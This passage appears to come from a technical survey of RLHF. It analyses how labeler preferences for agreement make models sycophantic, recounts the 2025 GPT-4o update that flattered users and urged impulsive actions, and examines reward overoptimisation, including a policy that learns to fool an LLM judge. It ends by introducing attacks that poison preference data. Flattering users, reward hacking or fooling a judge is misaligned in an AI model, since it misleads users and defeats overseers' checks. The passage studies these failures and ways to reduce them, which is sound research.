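Subtracting the share before training, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$, over the common denominator $Z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

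The numerator is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the reference policy's responses, those that show the behaviour tend to have higher $e^{r/\beta}$. The identity holds for any bounded $g$, so it applies to length, refusals or brand mentions.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the covariance takes a simpler form. Let $q$ be the share of reference responses that agree with the user, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among them, and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Then

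$$\text{change in share} = \frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}.$$

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

Suppose 20% of reference responses agree with the user's mistake, and each receives one unit more reward than a correction. At $\beta = 1$, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e$, about 2.72, so the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the share of responses that agree rises to 40%. With the same labels and reward but $\beta = 1/3$, the ratio is $e^3$, about 20, and the share rises to 83%.

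The table repeats the calculation for reference policies that seldom agree, with the same one-unit advantage.

| Reference responses that agree | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 96% |

A policy that almost never agrees barely moves in the first two columns, because the reward has hardly any agreement to reinforce (the factor $q(1-q)$ is tiny). Agreement can still become common when $\beta$ is small, as the last column shows. It passes one half once the reward gap divided by $\beta$ exceeds $\ln((1-q)/q)$, which is only 6.9 when one response in a thousand agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, which is too strong for small $\beta$.

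When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r) = \frac{q(1-q)}{\beta}\times(\text{mean reward of agreement} - \text{mean reward of correction}).$$

In the 20% example, this predicts 36% at $\beta = 1$ (the true figure is 40%) and 68% at $\beta = 1/3$ (the true figure is 83%).

The approximation depends only on average rewards, so under stronger optimisation it can predict the wrong direction of change. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1 and corrections usually score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. Suppose that one correction in a hundred scores 3, the rest score 0, and 20% of reference responses agree. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 36%. Under the stronger optimisation of $\beta = 1/3$, the rare high-scoring corrections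 dominate $m_0$, and agreement falls to 6%. A few agreeing responses with very high scores can have the opposite effect.

Best-of-N has its own version of the identity. Its weight on each reference probability is $N\,F(y)^{N-1}$ when rewards vary continuously, with $F(y)$ again the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$. The same subtraction then gives

$$\text{change in share} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,F^{N-1}\big).$$

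If every agreeing response outscored every correction, best-of-N would return a correction only when all N draws were corrections. Starting from 20%, agreement would then reach 36% at N = 2 and 83% at N = 8. Real scores overlap, which makes the increase smaller. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and the group means are still one unit apart, the better of two draws agrees 28% of the time rather than 36%. This overlap does not change the KL-penalised optimum, because it multiplies $m_1$ and $m_0$ by the same factor.

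### How labels produce the gap

On a prompt with a false belief, the comparisons that set agreement against correction are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise labeler bias by the average log-odds on these pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

Let $y_1$ be an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correcting one, each drawn from the reference policy. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the developer has unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, the fitted reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_0$ equals the log-odds that labelers prefer $y_1$. $B(x)$ is then the mean reward of agreement minus the mean reward of correction, so it is positive exactly when agreement has the higher mean reward.

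The mean-gap test can give a different answer from the overall win rate. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery that wins 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then beat corrections 54% of the time. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the tactful responses and −4.60 for the flattery, which gives a weighted average of −0.09. By the mean-gap test, weak optimisation should therefore reduce agreement.

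It does, but only when $\beta$ is above about 10. At $\beta = 1$ the crude responses have almost no weight left, the tactful ones have 1.5 times the weight of corrections, and agreement rises from 20% to 25%. To predict the effect of training, a developer therefore needs to compute $m_1$ and $m_0$ at the $\beta$ in use, because the sign of $B(x)$ is enough only near the limit of no optimisation.

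The result also weakens when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 and yet the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They prove a bound for such cases. If all the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the model's predictions are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, the mean reward gap is at least

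$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of three percentage points, the reward is guaranteed to favour agreement only if $B(x)$ exceeds 0.33, which corresponds to labelers choosing agreement about 58% of the time. With $\delta = 0.01$ the threshold rises to about 3, or 95% of the time, so the guarantee covers only strong biases once some preferences are nearly unanimous.

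This bias favours whatever stance the user takes. Labelers can favour agreement with a user who thinks minimum wages always destroy jobs and with one who thinks they never do. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why labelers might favor answers that agree with the user. Such an answer may feel kinder, even to a labeler who knows it is wrong, or the labeler may share the user's false belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so they conjecture, but do not test, that data of this kind yields more sycophantic models than data from independent labelers.

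A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from labels that contain no such bias. Suppose that every user in the data is right, and labelers prefer the correct answer 80% of the time. Correctness and agreement then always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, which is 1.39. A small penalty on large weights splits this sum equally, giving each a weight of 0.69. When a user has a false belief, the two weights cancel, and correcting the user earns the same reward as agreeing. The statistic $B(x)$ cannot detect this, because the theory behind it assumes that each prompt's rewards are fitted separately.

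### How often labels and reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a bias toward agreement is by scoring responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). The questions came from a sycophancy benchmark that draws on datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some prompts added a tentative wrong guess from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

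For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive responses had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the first answer than when the user offered a tentative guess, and the rates were similar across the three reward models.

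So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Even the 30–40% may partly reflect style, as the paper acknowledges, because the two sets of instructions could change tone and confidence as well as content. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

They then tested whether the measured gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only to imitate example answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Much of this follows from the best-of-N identity, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. The new finding is that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carried over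 to another model's ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model was more sycophantic across all prompts, but they did not trace that rise to particular labels.

Other reward models differ much more than these three. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first and measured how often the model no longer did so once the user suggested a wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% across five models. On PlausibleQA, another question set, it ranged from 12% to 58%.

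The best evidence about the labels themselves comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation, then compared preferred with rejected responses in three datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

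Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, and the datasets differed when users were wrong. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, labelers favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the pattern fits the conjecture about labelers who write the prompts. This support is weak, because the datasets also differ in their instructions, annotators and topics.

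Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these preferences weak, which is true for a single comparison, but a small $\beta$ can turn a weak preference into a strong behaviour. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF labelers chose the more validating response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. If the same gap applied to false claims, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise agreement with them from 20% to about 90%. The overall preference in Community Alignment, a gap of 0.10, would raise it from 20% to 40%.

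### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. They look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, and among such policies they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing response:

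$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the 20% example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{1/\beta}$, so $\lambda$ is 1 at every $\beta$. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, and agreement stays at 20%. Within both the agreeing and correcting groups, responses keep the relative probabilities that ordinary training would have given them. Where the reward already favours correction strongly enough to reduce agreement, $\lambda$ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

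The guarantee depends on information that developers rarely have. They must know which prompts contain a false belief, and they need a detector that recognises agreement in any form, including selective framing that endorses the belief without stating it. Training will also push the policy toward forms of agreement that the detector misses. A separate penalty for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single $\lambda$ for all prompts, which stops agreement from rising on average but lets it rise on some of them. The method also can't reduce agreement below its starting level, so if the reference policy agrees with 20% of false beliefs, the corrected policy does too.

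The paper does not test its penalty, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still unknown how much general quality this minimal correction would preserve compared with a cruder penalty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback on 28 April. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

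The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably amplified the shift.

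The covariance identity shows how a reweighting could do this. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.5 below correction, and user feedback scores it 1 above. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on user feedback, the combined reward puts agreement 0.2 below correction. With weights of 60% and 40%, it puts agreement 0.1 above. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy agrees 3% of the time with the first weights and 40% with the second, even though neither signal has changed.

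OpenAI's account fits this mechanism but does not establish it. The company published no figures for how strongly either signal favoured agreement, and no comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this part of the reward may not have come from comparisons. The case is good evidence that changing the mix of reward signals can make a model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that user ratings were the main cause.

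It also shows why the bias was hard to catch. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. People who reward agreement when they rate answers will probably also reward it when they try out a new model, so a user trial has the same bias as the training signal.

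### Evidence from 2026

Later data from another company also link user approval to harmful agreement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by validating a persecution story. Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more distorting response higher. The ratings are observational and come only from users who chose to give them, so they can't show that agreement caused the approval.

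Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification more directly. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to lead a judge to favour agreement, and had a language model write grading rubrics for them. For each value, they used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. At 1,000 steps, it was positive for all 20 values.

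The theory predicts this steady growth for a fixed bias as optimisation increases. But the final effect was small, at 39.9% compared with 36.9%, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to blaming preference training for sycophancy. It measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with three benchmarks. In all nine combinations of family and benchmark, the model that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

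The benchmark that comes closest to testing agreement with a false belief measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. Preference training raised that rate by 3.3 points in OLMo 3 and lowered it by more than 5 points in each of the other two families. But in all three families, the preferred responses in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

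These results are consistent with the identity. A tilt measured over a whole dataset may not hold on prompts where the user is wrong, and a reward that favours correction on those prompts will reduce sycophancy, as it did on many prompts in the best-of-N experiment. The starting rate also limits any increase. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, so even a strong tilt could have added at most 8.2 percentage points.

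Yang, Zehr and colleagues also found that the largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards, so preference labels cannot explain it directly. Labeler bias may still have entered indirectly at an earlier stage, because much of the imitation data came from larger models that had undergone preference training. The study could not measure their influence.

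## Does stronger optimisation make an error in the reward worse?

A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy follow the fitted reward more closely, both where the reward is right and where it is wrong. Stronger optimisation can therefore improve a policy at first, until the harm from the errors outweighs the gains.

### A rare bad response takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example with three possible responses to one prompt.

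| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, on which the bad response scores very high. On samples from the reference policy, the reward correlates positively with quality and, when two samples differ, ranks them correctly 92% of the time.

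Gans calculates that in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only the bad response and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The steps in between follow from the formula for the optimum.

| β | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
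| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Early on, the policy mostly replaces the mediocre response with the good one, because the reward gap between them is 0.14. Once the mediocre response has almost gone, the only gap left to exploit is the 0.02 by which the bad response outscores the good one. Quality peaks near $\beta = 0.035$ and drops below its starting level at about $\beta = 0.008$, while the average reward keeps rising.

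Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that, as $1/\beta$ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and quality under the current policy. This holds at every value of $\beta$, whereas the identity for sycophancy compared the final policy with the reference policy. In the example, the covariance starts positive and reaches zero near $\beta = 0.035$, which is where quality peaks. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses gives only the initial rate of change, which is little help in predicting where the peak will be.

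### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues ran the foundational experiment on this rise and fall. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

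The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, so every error in the proxies came from limited data, limited model size or imperfect fitting. Wrong labels would be an additional source of error.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, they found that the change in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

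where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. They found these forms by trying several, without deriving them from theory. But they did make one real prediction: having chosen the best-of-N curve on data up to N = 1,000, they extended the experiment to N = 60,000, and the curve still fitted.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N it lies at $d = a/2b$ and has height $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the safe distance and the best achievable gain. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and all the gain has gone by the time the policy is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far away. (The second curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right very close to the reference policy.)

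The coefficient $b$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training for four passes over the same ones did not.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

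Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. This finding may be sensitive to training settings.

Methods also differ in how much they optimise at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

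Gao and colleagues attribute most of $b$ to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which suggests collecting new labels as the policy moves. If developers split a reinforcement-learning run into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d\ln k$, or about $1.39\,b\,d$ for four stages. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

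### The same pattern in DPO and in robots

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov et al. (2024) reported that DPO and related methods show a similar rise and fall in performance, often within the first pass through the training data.

Bakshi and Bose found that stronger optimisation made errors in the reward more harmful in simulated robots. Their planner samples 256 action sequences around a policy that imitates example behaviour, and a reward model trained on preference comparisons scores them. The planner weights each sequence by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, the same formula as the RLHF optimum, so a lower $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. It then executes the first action of the weighted average. On a running task with crowd-sourced labels, lowering $\beta$ from 3 to 0.01 cut the true return from 480 to 262. With a perfect reward, the same change raised it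 from 884 to 980.

In the most striking case, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips, and the labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the author could decide. The resulting reward model had 97% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The imitation policy alone opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but at $\beta = 0.1$ and below, the planner failed in all 20 runs.

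The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs that the labeler couldn't decide. When the researchers ordered every pair by true return, strong optimisation opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they ordered pairs the same way but used only those the labeler had decided, strong optimisation never opened it. A planner choosing among small variations of one plan depends on close comparisons, which are the ones people find hardest.

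Ordinary accuracy tests missed the problem because they didn't cover the comparisons the planner had to make. Another drawer reward model, trained on 500 synthetic labels, ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return among the sequences the planner was choosing between.

Within each task, the true return roughly followed $a\,d - b\,d^2$, the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-N. The peak was not always in the middle of the tested range, as return fell from the start on the drawer task with few labels and rose throughout on a window-opening task. These are small reward models on simulated tasks, mostly with 10 runs per setting, so the shape of the curves is better evidence about language models than the exact values.

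### Light and heavy tails

Whether more optimisation eventually does harm depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-kt}$ for every $k > 0$, as it does for a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

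Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with variance one. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor does not change the distribution of $V$. As in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, only part of the gain in reward is a gain in utility, but utility rises by $1/\beta$ and so grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility also grows without limit whenever $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper bound, and $U$ has a continuous distribution.

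Heavy tails break the result because the KL penalty charges very little for rare, extreme events. Suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Consider a policy that produces such responses with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. It gains roughly 1 or more in average reward, at a KL cost of about

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1/t}{t^{-3}} = \frac{2\ln t}{t}.$$

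That is 0.09 at $t = 100$ and 0.002 at $t = 10{,}000$. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same quantity is $1 - (\ln t)/t$, which approaches 1 instead of 0 as $t$ grows.

The same construction works for any target reward, so with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Their true utility barely changes if $V$ is light-tailed, because they almost always behave as the reference policy does. This half of the theory doesn't assume that error and utility are independent. It shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will usually find them.

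To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for extreme inputs, but using the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This evidence suggests light tails, though no search can cover all possible texts.

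Light tails might seem to rule out the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and utility are not independent, so responses with large errors in their favour also tend to be worse. They show how easily dependence spoils the guarantee. Let $V$ be standard normal, and let the error have mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and be exactly zero elsewhere. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of utility. Even so, very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary responses with lucky errors, and selecting for them cannot push average utility above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within that range better responses need less luck, which makes the limit 1.)

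El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate useless optimisation from harmful optimisation. They keep only the options with the highest measured scores and ask whether score and goal still correlate among them. In the weak form of Goodhart's law the correlation falls to zero, so further selection achieves nothing. In the strong form it turns negative, and further selection does harm. For an error independent of the goal, they obtain:

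| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly; the goal keeps improving |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Weak: the goal stops improving |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Strong: the goal improves, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
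| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Strong |

The correlation turns negative because, when errors follow a power law, their average overshoot grows in proportion to the threshold they must exceed. An error that must exceed 10 overshoots by ten times as much on average as one that must exceed 1. Poor options need larger errors to reach the cutoff score, so they overshoot it further and end up with the highest scores.

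When the goal is uniformly distributed and the error follows a power law, even mild selection can do harm. If the score and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, the paper's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than about the top half, which is roughly best-of-2. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or roughly best-of-7.

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high score may fail to improve the average goal but cannot lower it, because better options need a smaller upward error to reach any given score. The average can fall only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail for worse options. In that case, selection drives the average goal toward minus infinity. The three-response example has bounded rewards, and so the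 lightest possible tails, but quality still ends up far below its starting point because the error inflates the worst response's score the most.

### Chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty is also weak in the three-response example. A policy that gives only the bad response, which has a reference probability of 2%, has a KL divergence of $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, from the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ under the reference policy. For the same policy, it is 49.

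There is a good reason to use this measure. Let $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response, with average $\bar e$ under the reference policy. The amount by which the reward overstates the policy's true improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{sd}_{\text{ref}}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Bakshi and Bose show that no smaller bound holds if all one knows is the spread of the errors. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a similar bound using the policy's distance from the reward model's training data. If the typical (root-mean-square) error on that data is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 24, their bound allows an error of 0.5 in the policy's average reward. On a scale from 0 to 1,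 that guarantees very little.

Audrey Huang, Wenhao Zhan and colleagues proposed a chi-squared version of preference optimisation in 2024, and Bakshi and Bose credit this work with guarantees that KL regularisation cannot give. Half the chi-squared divergence is nearly equal to the KL divergence for small changes. In the three-response example, using it instead of the KL divergence at a penalty weight of 0.005 cuts the bad response's probability from 69% to 12% and raises quality from 0.55 to 0.84. The highest quality at any weight also rises slightly, from 0.862 to 0.878. But the bad response still has the highest reward, and at weights below 0.0004 the policy gives only that response.

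The robot experiments are less encouraging. At $\beta = 0.01$, chi-squared weights raised the return on the running task from 262 to 364, but on the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels their return was 480, compared with 504 for the standard weights. With human labels, both methods left the drawer shut in every run. The two methods gave similar returns at equal distances from the starting policy, so Bakshi and Bose conclude that chi-squared weights help mainly by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

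They had more success choosing the strength of optimisation from an estimate of the error. Their rule, a form of pessimism, maximises the improvement guaranteed under the least favourable error of a given spread. If the estimated error varies as much across the candidate plans as the scores do, no improvement is certain and the planner doesn't optimise at all. With the error estimated from 100 correctly ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates, the rule kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer task and a similar plate-sliding task. On the window task, where stronger optimisation helped, the rule's caution lost some of the benefit.

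### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Another method periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory, this only strengthens optimisation. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as after a single round with weight $\beta/i$. Twenty rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the three-response policy the probabilities in the row for 0.005, where the bad response has 69%.

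Yet Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets often improved real training. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty. Resets also did clearly better for two of the other three models and made almost no difference for the last. Lowering $\beta$ without resets did not work as well, so the benefit must come from the path training takes and from stopping short of the exact optimum.

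Their explanation is that long training between resets leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. If true quality varies smoothly, two nearly identical responses should not have very different scores, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error. Gradient regularisation steers training toward flat regions directly by penalising the squared length of the policy's gradient. The supporting proof assumes that responses vary continuously with normally distributed noise. Text does not vary this way, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

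On a general instruction-following dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter model achieved these win rates against reference answers:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 44.2% |
| Reference resets | 49.2% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% |

The advantage over the KL penalty was smaller, at about 1.6 percentage points, for both the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter models. The KL penalty still helped even though Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate, which complicates the finding that the penalty only acts like early stopping.

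In a test on school mathematics, regularisation prevented a collapse in accuracy but did not remove all the harm from errors in the reward. The reward was a score from a small language model acting as judge, rather than a model fitted to comparisons. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation reached 75.7% when an exact check of the answer replaced the judge, so the judge's mistakes still lowered accuracy by about eight points.

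Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a reward peak that is flat but wrong. They did not encounter one, but a shared bias toward longer or more agreeable answers may well create one, since it raises the scores of many similar responses by similar amounts.

### Correcting the reward itself

All these penalties leave the reward unchanged and limit how far the policy can exploit it. To remove an error, developers need new information about the responses that the policy is moving toward. Bakshi and Bose tried this on the drawer task, still with 500 synthetic labels. They used half the labels on the original data and the other half on behaviour that the planner produced while optimising the first reward model. With strong optimisation, the return was then 834 instead of 504. When they also subtracted a penalty wherever five reward models disagreed, the return reached 975,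 above the imitation policy's 898.

New labels help only if they don't repeat the errors in the old ones. One author's labels had trained the drawer reward model. When the same author also ranked the 100 pairs used to estimate the model's error, the estimate was too optimistic, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked the pairs, the planner barely optimised and succeeded in all 10. The first author's rankings also worked once the researchers corrected for the roughly 70% of pairs that this author had called ties.

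## How many corrupted comparisons does it take to reach a chosen policy?

An attacker chooses a target policy, then works out how to corrupt the data so that training produces it. The size of the attack is the smallest number of labels they must change, or comparisons they must add, to bring the optimal policy within some tolerance of the target. Nika and colleagues measure how close the two policies are by summing the absolute differences between their response probabilities for each prompt, then averaging over prompts.

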